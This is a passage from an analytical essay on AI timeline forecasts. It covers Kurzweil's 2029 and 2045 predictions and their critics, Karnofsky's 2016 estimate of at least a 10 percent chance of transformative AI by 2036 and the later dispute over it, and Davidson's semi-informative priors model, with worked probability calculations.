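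Allen and Greaves called the obstacle a "complexity brake". Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their example of a bird. A complete diagram of its anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because programmers would also need to know how the parts work together. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly argued that data about the brain may grow exponentially while insight grows only at a steady pace.

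In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen did not seem to have read the book and had cited only the 2001 essay. The book does contain an answer to Allen. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, or between 30 and 100 million without repetition, which is less than the program for Microsoft Word. The brain's initial design must therefore be fairly compact. The genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum only once, and the brain repeats it billions of times. This is a good argument that the design is short, but a short design can still produce something very hard to understand. Kurzweil himself estimated that experience makes the brain about a billion times more complex than the genome.

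AI has since advanced mostly by Allen's last route. Companies train language models on huge amounts of text, without first working out how the brain works. So Allen could be right about neuroscience and still wrong about AI. Kurzweil favoured copying the brain, but his 2001 essay also predicted that computers would learn to read by the 2010s and could then work through all the world's literature. This prediction was much closer to what happened than the one about robots in the bloodstream.

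The physicist Theodore Modis criticised Kurzweil's curves, including the choice of data points. Kurzweil had used lists of historical milestones compiled by Modis to show major events happening closer and closer together. People who compile such lists know more about recent centuries and tend to include more events from them, which can make change appear to accelerate. Modis also argued that real growth processes follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. He expects only another hundredfold increase from the point where Kurzweil sees growth about to explode.

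Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He counted five such technologies in a century of computing and expected the sixth to be three-dimensional molecular circuits, probably made from carbon nanotubes. Today's AI still runs on the fifth, integrated circuits. Past replacements are some reason to expect another, but they can't show that it will arrive on time.

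The economist John Quiggin doubted that faster computers would transform everything else. He began his *Singularity draft review* (2005) by noting that Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as in his great-grandfather's day. Computing had advanced rapidly, while progress in transport and much else had become very slow.

Quiggin thought the outcome depended on how much more computation people buy as it gets cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If the price of computation halves and people buy twice as much, they spend the same and the elasticity is one. If they buy more than twice as much, computing takes up a growing share of the economy and overall growth moves towards computing's own growth rate. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks until computing is almost free and hardly matters to growth. Quiggin thought the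 elasticity was slightly above one. He called the singularity science fiction, but would not rule out extremely rapid growth.

The economic record since then supports his caution. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* found that American growth exceeded 3.5 percent in only two years between 2002 and 2024. One was 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and the other was 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

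Quiggin republished his review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The joke is that fusion power has been 20 years away for decades. The comparison doesn't fit Kurzweil, whose date was 40 years away in 2005 and is 19 years away now. Taken literally, the subtitle puts superhuman AI in 2046, one year after Kurzweil's date. The new introduction contains no new evidence of a delay.

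In November, Quiggin reposted a more specific version of the review as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). He wrote that superintelligent agents might take over the economy, or AI might transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely untouched. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but thought nobody could be sure.

### Grading Kurzweil's predictions

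Kurzweil often cites his record. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions he had made in 1999 for 2009, and counted 127, or 86 percent, as correct or essentially correct. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that score and adds that some independent estimates are much lower. One came from Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, who asked volunteers to judge the predictions for 2009. They rated a little over 40 percent as true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, volunteers found more than half to be plainly false.

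Much of the difference comes from how generously the grader reads a prediction. For example, a forecast that people will commonly wear computers in their clothing is correct if a phone in a pocket counts, but wrong if the computer has to be part of the garment. Graders must also decide whether a technology counts if it exists but few people use it, and whether to forgive a delay of a year or two. Kurzweil graded his own predictions, and the label "essentially correct" allows a generous answer to each of these questions.

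The score also depends on how graders divide a paragraph into predictions. One forecast about speech recognition can become five predictions about where people will use it, and all five may succeed or fail together. Even a fair score would be weak evidence about 2045, because a forecaster can do well on portable computers and wireless networks over ten years and still be wrong about an unprecedented event forty years ahead. Kurzweil's score fell between 2009 and 2019, which suggests that the longer forecasts were harder.

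### 2029 from the vantage point of late 2026

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is three years away and looks much more plausible than it did in 2005. Some forecasters now expect superhuman AI even sooner. Smith says almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about a possible intelligence explosion.

Whether Kurzweil is right about 2029 may depend on the test. His 2005 book was about computers passing the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. But *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That includes physical work such as wiring a house, which the researchers in the 2023 survey did not expect from machines until about 2040. The experts at the University of Sydney also pointed out in July 2026 that AI cannot yet learn "on the run". 2029 is now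 a reasonable guess for work at a computer, but it still looks early for everything people do.

If Kurzweil is right that machines will reach human-level intelligence in 2029, his 2045 date becomes harder to defend. He wrote that such a machine would "necessarily soar past" human intelligence, yet he left 16 years between the two dates. Good and Vinge expected machines to improve themselves much faster than that. Kurzweil would have to argue that the singularity must still wait for hardware, but his calculation does not include AI systems that speed up chip design or get more out of each chip.

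### How the date spread

The 2005 book was a bestseller, and in February 2011 Time ran the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Kurzweil expects technology to defeat ageing, but he calculated the 2045 date from computing power, not lifespan.

The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, came out in 2024, three years later than planned, with the 2029 and 2045 dates unchanged. In an interview that year, Kurzweil said people would expand intelligence "a millionfold by 2045". In 2005 his figure had been a billion, a thousand times larger.

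Some newspapers and magazines have reported much earlier dates. In 2025 Popular Mechanics reported that the singularity might arrive within six months. The story drew on the research firm AIMultiple's review of 8,590 predictions, which was also the source for the Live Science article. Most of the surveys of researchers in the review were about AGI and pointed to around 2040. The six-month figure came from one person, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, whom the review listed as expecting the singularity by 2026.

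In an essay published in October 2024, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", meaning systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The review presented his earliest date as his expected date and treated powerful AI as the singularity. The magazine then counted the months to 2026 and put the result in a headline. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, calls such coverage "CEO said a thing" journalism.

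In November 2026 a Croatian newspaper reprinted another Popular Mechanics article, Orf's *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* ("People will reach the singularity within 19 years", 2026). The article repeats Kurzweil's existing forecast, since 19 years from 2026 is 2045. It also misstates the basis for his other date. According to Orf, Kurzweil reasoned in 1999 that AGI would arrive once technology could perform a trillion operations per second, which he expected in 2029. But in a 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 20,000 times that figure. By the projections in his 2005 book, an ordinary $1,000 computer would have reached a trillion operations per second by about 2014.

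## 2036: how a 20-year window became a date

The year 2036 goes back to a decision about how to spend charitable money. In May 2016, when Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* how soon he thought transformative AI might arrive. He wanted to know whether the chance over the next 20 years was large enough to justify starting work immediately, not which year was most likely, and the post never mentions 2036.

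### Two probabilities for one window

Karnofsky called his estimate of at least 10 percent "moderately robust". He meant that he was fairly, but not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also produce an estimate of 10 percent or more. He was highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1 percent.

An estimate is robust if further research is unlikely to change it much, whether the probability is high or low. No amount of study will change a coin's 50 percent chance of heads, but an hour's reading might turn a 50 percent chance that one unfamiliar football team will beat another into 80 percent. Karnofsky meant that more research might take his estimate below 10 percent, but almost certainly not below 1 percent.

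Karnofsky also added a more detailed test to his rough comparison with the industrial revolution. AI would count as transformative if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that went on to transform the world. It would also count if it could do most of the world's full-time jobs, as they stood in 2016, for about what people cost, or if AI-based surveillance or weapons drove the transformation. Any one of these was enough, so an AI that excelled at research could pass even if it was useless at most other jobs. Karnofsky said that having so many ways to qualify mattered to his estimate.

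### What the estimate rested on

Karnofsky looked at surveys and trends, and found both to be weak evidence. The survey he thought most useful, by Müller and Bostrom, implied a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2024 using the median answer, or by 2034 using the mean. But the respondents had probably answered without much thought. Their dates might have been too early because they were unusually keen on AI, or too late because they overlooked how fast money and people were entering the field. As for trends, affordable computers might already match the brain's processing power, but he thought this had very limited bearing on what AI could do.

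He gave more weight to long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were friends he had met through the charity evaluator GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. All three were early in their careers, and he acknowledged that they did not represent the field.

The advisers and three other early-career researchers listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. The list did not look especially long. Some of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error or a better understanding of the brain. Taken together, the group's views pointed to a chance of 10 percent or more.

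Much depended on whether intelligence needs many specialised methods or a few general ones. Researchers must solve tasks such as writing a memo and designing an experiment one at a time if each requires a different algorithm, but one breakthrough could carry over to many tasks if the brain reuses a few methods. Karnofsky thought the evidence allowed either, but that the recent success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, favoured general methods. The best error rate in a well-known image recognition contest had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, below the 5.1 percent of a trained human. Deep learning had also improved speech recognition and helped AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. He saw a real possibility that deep learning, with perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough. Later progress supports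 this part of the argument, since a single kind of system, the language model, now writes memos, designs experiments and proves theorems.

Karnofsky acknowledged that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the likelihood of transformative AI in the coming decades, and that trying might be futile. His view depended on many undocumented conversations, so he did not expect to convince outsiders. The list of open problems was not public either. Readers who wanted to check his view would have had to become experts or find advisers they trusted as much as he trusted his.

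Open Philanthropy did look for critics. Karnofsky reports in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post from the same year, that the organisation asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers outside its circle and had held 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. The 10 percent is therefore best understood as the judgement of a small, well-informed group of friends, which a sympathetic sample of other researchers did not find unreasonable.

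### Why 10 percent was enough

A simple example shows how a 10 percent chance can settle a decision. Suppose a funder can spend a grant on a health programme that will certainly save 200 lives, or on AI safety research. The research is useless unless transformative AI arrives within 20 years. If it does arrive, the research has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill ten million people. The expected number of lives saved is

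chance of transformative AI × 1/2,000 × 10,000,000 = chance × 5,000

At 10 percent this comes to 500 lives, and at 50 percent it comes to 2,500. The research is the better choice in both cases, so the funder doesn't need to find out which figure is right. At 1 percent it comes to only 50 lives, and the health programme is better. The two options are equal at 4 percent.

In this example, the 1 percent that Karnofsky was sure of would not be enough, so the decision would depend on the less certain 10 percent. The 10 percent also mattered to Open Philanthropy's real decision. Karnofsky wrote that if he had not believed in it, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but with a lower priority.

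Karnofsky did not publish a calculation like this, but argued more generally that the stakes were far higher than in American policy, where Open Philanthropy also made grants. He thought this more than made up for a 10 percent chance of mattering within 20 years. The commitment in 2016 was also limited, consisting mainly of senior staff time, with a review after about a year.

He considered a 20-year window urgent for a philanthropist because new research fields grow slowly. The short window also weakened an objection he had once taken seriously, that early safety research would be wasted because AI would change so much before it became dangerous. The research is less likely to be wasted if the dangerous systems are only 20 years away.

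In the example, the research has a 99.995 percent chance of saving nobody. This is uncomfortably close to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a chance you give him, he can name a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile. If you decide by expected value, anyone can get your wallet by promising enough.

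Karnofsky had argued before, including in the case of AI risk, that being unable to prove a probability is very low does not show that it is reasonably high, and he still held that view. He thought his 10 percent was different because he had investigated, and the results could have lowered it if the list of open problems had been longer or his advisers more pessimistic about progress. He also believed he could tell a 10 percent chance from a 5 percent one. For comparison, he gave at most 5 percent to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same to a highly effective drug against a broad range of cancers. He thought it would take at least another 6 to 12 months for his estimate to fall below 10 percent.

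The best of these reasons is that the investigation could have lowered the number. The last is weaker, because an opinion can be hard to change and still be wrong. None of them supports the other small number in the example, the 1 in 2,000 chance that the research makes the difference. If that chance is 1 in 20,000, the research saves 50 lives on average even if the chance of transformative AI is 10 percent, and the health programme is better. Karnofsky's biggest reservation about the cause had long been whether anyone could do useful work on such a distant technology.

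In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that government officials who are told an event has a 20 percent chance learn little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They advise officials to use forecasts to build scenarios for planning. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. These planners ask whether the scenario is plausible, how serious it would be and how well prepared they are. For this purpose, "10 percent by 2036" is enough if it shows that transformative AI by then is plausible.

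Planners can favour measures that would be useful whenever the technology arrives, such as expertise in testing AI systems, and leave others until they observe changes in AI. The RAND researchers suggest that if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research, officials should rethink any plan that assumes a late date. In 2016, Karnofsky similarly preferred work that would help in many scenarios to work that depended on a precise prediction.

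Scenario planners still need probabilities, because they have to leave out what they consider too unlikely. Scenario planning also doesn't determine how much to spend. The RAND review warns that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution, and that premature rules have drawbacks too, such as favouring large companies over start-ups. With an expected-value calculation, a funder at least has to compare AI with other uses of the money, even if several of the numbers are guesses.

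### The spread of the 2036 cut-off

After Muehlhauser's footnote turned the window into a date, Open Philanthropy's later reports used 2036 as a test year. In one, Davidson estimated the chance of AGI from the number of years researchers had tried and failed to build it. In another, his colleague Ajeya Cotra used a "biological anchors" model, which compares the computation needed to train AI with the computation done in nature. In 2021, Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* brought the reports' results together with a survey of AI researchers.

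| Source of the estimate | Event | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | HLMI | about 20% | about 70% |
| Cotra's model | Transformative AI | more than 10% | about 80% |
| Davidson's estimate | AGI | 8% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | Transformative AI | more than 10% | about 67% |

The estimates refer to different events, and although they look fairly close for 2036, the highest is four times the lowest by 2100. A single figure also leaves out the uncertainty within each method. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Cotra's estimates for 2036 ranged from 2 percent on conservative assumptions to 45 percent on aggressive ones.

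The estimates are also not fully independent of the 2016 forecast. Karnofsky told readers that many of the reports came from Open Philanthropy, which he then co-led. Outside specialists had reviewed the main ones, but he acknowledged that no expert consensus supported a claim like "at least 10 percent by 2036". No academic field studied the question. He didn't think AI researchers could answer it by themselves, any more than solar or oil companies could be left to forecast climate change.

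Karnofsky understood why some readers would want to wait for hundreds of experts to examine the arguments, but thought this might take too long. He compared the situation to a slow-motion pandemic, in which there is reason to expect something big before institutions know how to respond. He also thought publishing the claim was a good way to attract people who could refute it. In another 2021 post, *Forecasting transformative AI*, he conceded that the long record of steady economic growth made him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

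The forecast became simpler as it spread. In a 2024 guide to its staff's writings, Open Philanthropy described the 2016 post as presenting arguments for a ">10% chance" of transformative AI by 2036. The guide replaced "at least" with "more than" and omitted both the remarks about robustness and the 1 percent. Open Philanthropy also explained there that it had no institutional view on AI because its staff often disagreed.

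### The same 10 percent in 2016, 2021 and 2026

A probability with a fixed cut-off year should normally fall as that year approaches and nothing happens. Suppose the chance of transformative AI is the same every year, and call it q. If the chance over the 20 years from 2016 to 2036 is 10 percent, the chance of getting through all 20 without it is 90 percent:

(1 − q)²⁰ = 0.9

This gives q ≈ 0.53 percent a year. Once ten years have passed without transformative AI, the chance that it arrives in the remaining ten is

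1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ = 1 − √0.9 ≈ 5.1 percent

Someone who still says 10 percent in 2026 is therefore making a more aggressive forecast than someone who said it in 2016, because the yearly chance has to be twice as high.

| Year of the forecast | Years left until 2036 | What remains of the original 10 percent | Yearly chance needed to say 10 percent again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20 | 10% | 0.53% |
| 2021 | 15 | 7.6% | 0.70% |
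| 2026 | 10 | 5.1% | 1.05% |
| 2031 | 5 | 2.6% | 2.1% |

The yearly chance need not be constant. If it started near zero in 2016 and climbed steadily, a 7.6 percent chance would remain for the last ten years. Under any pattern, whatever part of the 10 percent was assigned to the years before 2026 no longer applies.

AI's rapid progress between 2016 and 2021 gave Karnofsky good reason to raise his yearly chance, although repeating the same number made his view look unchanged. He had also become more specific about the event. The 2016 test allowed for surveillance and weapons, while in 2021 he concentrated on AI that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. If that is harder to achieve, the 2021 forecast was bolder for this reason too.

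In 2021 he also gave transformative AI about a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060, so he thought it more likely to come after 2036 than before. If his figure for 2036 was exactly 10 percent, the average yearly chance was 0.7 percent until then and 2.4 percent from 2036 to 2060.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by moving the cut-off year forward. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, whose question again looked 20 years ahead. At a constant 0.53 percent a year, the chance from 2023 to 2043 is the same 10 percent as before. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it below 1 percent by multiplying the probabilities of a series of necessary steps. They stressed how demanding the contest's definition was, since it required AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

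### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's past views

Others thought Open Philanthropy's dates were much too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused it of using bad forecasts to decide what to fund and of promoting them at the expense of better ones. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI and had received money from Open Philanthropy. His main example was Cotra's 2020 report, which put the median date about 30 years away. He invited insiders to show that anyone who expected AI sooner had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

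Yudkowsky did not accept "10 percent by 2036" as a defence. He compared it to a scene on a ship that has hit an iceberg. Passengers are starting to listen to someone calling them to the lifeboats when a man in an expensive suit announces that, by his own analysis, there is a 10 percent chance of the ship sinking as early as next week. Although the man is acknowledging a danger, the passengers take him to mean that they can stay where they are.

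In the discussion below the post, Karnofsky replied that he now gave transformative AI more than a 50 percent chance by 2036, and even by about 2031. A 50 percent chance spread evenly over six years is about 11 percent a year, compared with 0.7 percent a year for a forecast of exactly 10 percent made in 2021. He accepted that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was, but he knew of very few people whose equally specific forecasts now looked more accurate. He credited one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario.

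Karnofsky also separated good predictions from good decisions. A trader can decide whether to buy or sell a share without working out the probability of every future price. A chance of 10 to 50 percent by 2036 had seemed to him "plenty to motivate urgent action". Between 2016 and 2022 he spent considerable time asking what Open Philanthropy should fund if only ten, five or three years remained. Many of the people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for technical safety research and less effort on policy. He thought following their advice would often have made things worse.

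Other replies supported him on the funding. One former grantee agreed that a median of about 30 years fairly summarised the organisation's view around 2020, but doubted that it had much effect on grants for technical research. People who fund such work tend to plan for early arrival anyway, because they have more influence over what happens in that case. Another commenter cited the 2016 post, in which Karnofsky said the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was important to the priority he gave the subject. The post is the best evidence in the discussion because he wrote it at the time and not in response to criticism. It contradicts the claim that only late dates guided the funding, though it can't show whether the grants were good.

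Yudkowsky answered that grantees learn what a funder wants to hear and, if the funder thinks the danger is probably distant, will write papers to match. He expected such papers to do more harm than good. He pointed to the essay contest, where he said all the prize money went to entries arguing for later dates or lower risk. But the former grantee remembered an Open Philanthropy staff member once refusing to reveal an opinion, so that researchers would not adapt their own views to it.

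It is still unclear whether the forecasts were far too low. One commenter compared Cotra's median of 2050 with an even-odds bet that Yudkowsky had made in 2017, half in jest, that AI would kill everyone by 2030. The commenter thought Yudkowsky would be closer if AI capable of this arrived before 2037, which he or she gave about a 55 percent chance, and Cotra would be closer if it arrived later. Yudkowsky objected that he had never offered a rival date. He had told Cotra that nobody knew, and that if she insisted on a direction, her timelines were too long.

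A forecast of "at least 10 percent" is also hard to call too low, because it would still be correct if the true chance were 60 percent. In late 2021 Karnofsky could sympathise with people who put the chance by 2036 at 40 or 50 percent, but found it hard to see how anyone could go below 10. His published figure was therefore the bottom of the range he considered reasonable. Yudkowsky's complaint about the man in the suit is strongest here, since readers who saw only the 10 percent could easily have mistaken it for Karnofsky's best guess.

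## 8 percent by 2036: an estimate from the years without success

Karnofsky's 10 percent depended on what AI researchers thought they still had to solve. His colleague Davidson set that kind of evidence aside in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He imagines a person who goes into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year this person learns how many researchers work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks what chance of AGI by 2036 this person should give in 2021, knowing that nobody has built it yet. His answer is about 8 percent, and other assumptions he finds plausible give 1 to 18 percent.

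Davidson kept 2036 "for concreteness and historical reasons", so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more than a person would cost. The definition does not require robots. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the work, describes the result as a starting point that people can raise or lower using what they know about AI itself.

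### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. Three sunrises in a row would not justify certainty about a fourth, so Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After N sunrises, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

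The same rule works for something that has never happened. Suppose each calendar year of AI research is a trial, meaning one attempt that either produces AGI or fails. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

because nearly all the numbers cancel. That leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

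Davidson thought this was much too high. In 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial, and with monthly trials the chance of success within ten years rises to 99 percent. Laplace's rule goes wrong in the same way with a building that has stood for only a month. It gives roughly even odds that the building will be gone after another month, because it leaves out the fact that most buildings last for decades.

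### A more general rule

Davidson kept Laplace's method but made four of its assumptions adjustable:

- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The trial definition sets what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research.
- The first-trial probability, written 1/N, is the chance that the very first attempt succeeds.
- The number of virtual successes, v, is the number of imaginary successes in the record before the start date.

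If v imaginary successes make up a share 1/N of the imaginary record, that record must contain v × N trials. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

v/(v × N + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. The larger v is, the less each failure lowers the forecast. Someone who starts with a chance of 1 in 100 and then observes 100 failures will lower it to 1 in 200 if v is 1, to 1 in 110 if v is 10, and to 1 in 1,100 if v is 0.1. Davidson found the change too small when v is 10 and far too large when v is 0.1, and preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

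When v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). With yearly trials from 1956 and a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was

16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379 ≈ 4.2 percent

The result depends mostly on the first-trial probability.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, as of the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, as of the end of 2026 |
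|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

To choose a value, Davidson compared AGI with four groups of other achievements. He thought the most relevant were ambitious technologies that an established field of science was openly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Since the list left out failures, he settled on a cautious 25 percent chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a value of 1 in 300. Famous mathematical conjectures provided the best data, with about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, but they resemble AGI least. Inventions that transformed work and society are rare, and most of the technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 will not arrive within a decade, so these last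 two groups both suggested a value below about 1 in 100.

Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and said that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, also warns that the choice of comparisons strongly affects the conclusions.

The start date matters less. Moving it to 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a brain might need, raises the chance only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2 percent, but this counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year today. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the time before 1956 amounted to only 139 trials, and the chance came to about 3 percent.

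These figures weaken a common argument for scepticism, that people have tried to build AGI for decades and failed. If someone began with a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1 in 1,064. Their forecast for 2036 is low because, before anyone had tried, they already expected AGI to take many centuries. The failures do more to rule out extreme optimism, as Laplace's rule shows.

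### How 4 percent became 8

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore tried a second definition, in which a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI will take. Under this definition, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 10,000 counts as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

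He set the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as before. AI had grown faster. The number of published papers had risen by about 11 percent a year for two decades, so each calendar year counted as about two and a half ordinary ones. The 64 years of failure become about 160 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 contain about 40 more:

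40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1) = 40/499 ≈ 8 percent

The extra failures make each new trial less promising, but the extra trials more than make up for it.

Under a third definition, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the computation used to train the largest AI model. This definition gave an estimate of 15 percent, partly because Davidson expected training runs to keep growing fast. He also gave half the weight to calculations that count trials only from the point when computers became powerful enough to rival a brain, so they include few failures.

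For his final estimate, Davidson gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30 percent and put the remaining 10 percent on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had most strongly predicted success before 2021. The result was 7.5 percent, which he rounded to 8. Counting researcher-years alone also gives 8 percent, by coincidence.

For the low end of his range, he started from a 1 in 1,000 chance, ignored computation and gave a 20 percent probability to AGI being impossible. For the high end, he started from 1 in 100, began most of the counts in 2000 or later, and assumed that a company would spend $100 billion on a single training run by 2036. He set the weights by intuition in every case.

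When forecasters allow for the possibility that AGI is impossible, the one who was more optimistic in 1956 can be slightly more pessimistic by 2020. Consider two people who each put the chance that it is impossible at 20 percent. The first thinks that AGI, if possible, had a 1 in 10 chance of arriving in the first year. Sixty-four years without success are so surprising on that view that by 2020 this person thinks AGI is probably impossible, and gives it a 5.9 percent chance of arriving by 2036. The second starts from 1 in 100, is less surprised, and ends up at 6.3 percent.

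### The same rule at the end of 2026

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there have been 70 failures and ten years remain. With yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the chance by 2036 is

10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379 ≈ 2.6 percent

The estimate fell from 4.2 percent almost entirely because fewer years remain before 2036. The chance of AGI arriving in the next year fell only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. Davidson calculated that his full model's estimate would also fall, from 8 percent to 4.6 percent, if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

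Improvements in AI cannot raise the formula's forecast. Between 2020 and 2026, language models went from writing passable paragraphs to proving theorems, but the yearly rule counts six failures, the same as if the models had not improved. Davidson knew about this limitation, but in 2021 he expected it to make his short-term forecasts too high, because AI was then so far from AGI. It now probably makes them too low. The 2.6 percent accounts only for the passage of time, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a current forecast.

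### Objections to the method

Some readers thought Davidson had been too quick to reject Laplace. In the discussion below *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (Davidson, 2021), the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that the organisers of the Dartmouth conference were "gloriously optimistic". They had hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. Davidson doubted that even they would have given AGI a 50 percent chance within a year, and thought they would have been wrong to do so, since even a list of unusually fast technological successes averaged more than 50 years.

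Sempere also suspected double counting. People may call AGI "highly ambitious" only because they know that decades of work have failed to produce it. If Davidson lowered the first-trial probability for that reason and then lowered the forecast again for each failure, he used the same evidence twice. Davidson replied that "highly ambitious" would have been a fair description even in 1956, because AGI would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that hindsight might have made his range too conservative. This is hard to rule out, because anyone choosing the number in 2021 already knew that the previous 64 years of work had not produced AGI.

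A harsher critic, commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong, called the model "useless". The critic saw no clear first trial and thought it absurd to give every trial the same chance, because the earliest attempts at any invention have almost no hope and success becomes likely only once the necessary knowledge and materials exist. Another commenter cited Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of plant materials as light bulb filaments, each about as likely to work as the last. The critic replied that inventors had been making electric lights since early in the 19th century, and that no amount of effort would have produced one in ancient Greece. The long history of electric lighting doesn't look like a series of equal trials, even though Edison's search at the end of it does.

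Davidson had anticipated the complaint about equal trials and built versions of the model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so that the chance starts near zero and rises over some decades. If the chance of success within the first century stays at 25 percent, a version with 100 separate parts gives 6.9 percent by 2036 instead of 4.2 percent. The forecast rises because the model moves probability from the 1950s and 1960s, when success was almost impossible, to later decades. This answers the complaint well, although it assumes no knowledge of how many parts are still missing.

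The critic on LessWrong also pointed out that AGI may come in degrees. A system that does 90 percent of cognitive tasks counts as a failure under the model's definition, even though it may change the world and make complete success much more likely. Davidson admitted that his judgements were too rough to distinguish between slightly easier and slightly harder definitions of AGI. His 8 percent could therefore apply equally well to several milestones that may arrive years apart.

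One academic reviewer objected to combining everything into a single probability, because it hides how little anyone knows. Karnofsky had at least said how robust his estimate was. Davidson's reply gives an example of how that information can affect a decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. AGI is near in one of five equally credible models and far away in the other four. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who goes by averages will not invest. Someone who wants to limit their worst regret will invest, because they could lose 2 by not investing and only 1 by investing.

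Davidson accepted the point but said he had wanted to start with the simplest analysis. Comparing ways to decide would have meant listing the possible actions and estimating what each was worth. His range of 1 to 18 percent preserves some of the uncertainty, but people who quote only the 8 percent leave it out.

### Multiplying the steps

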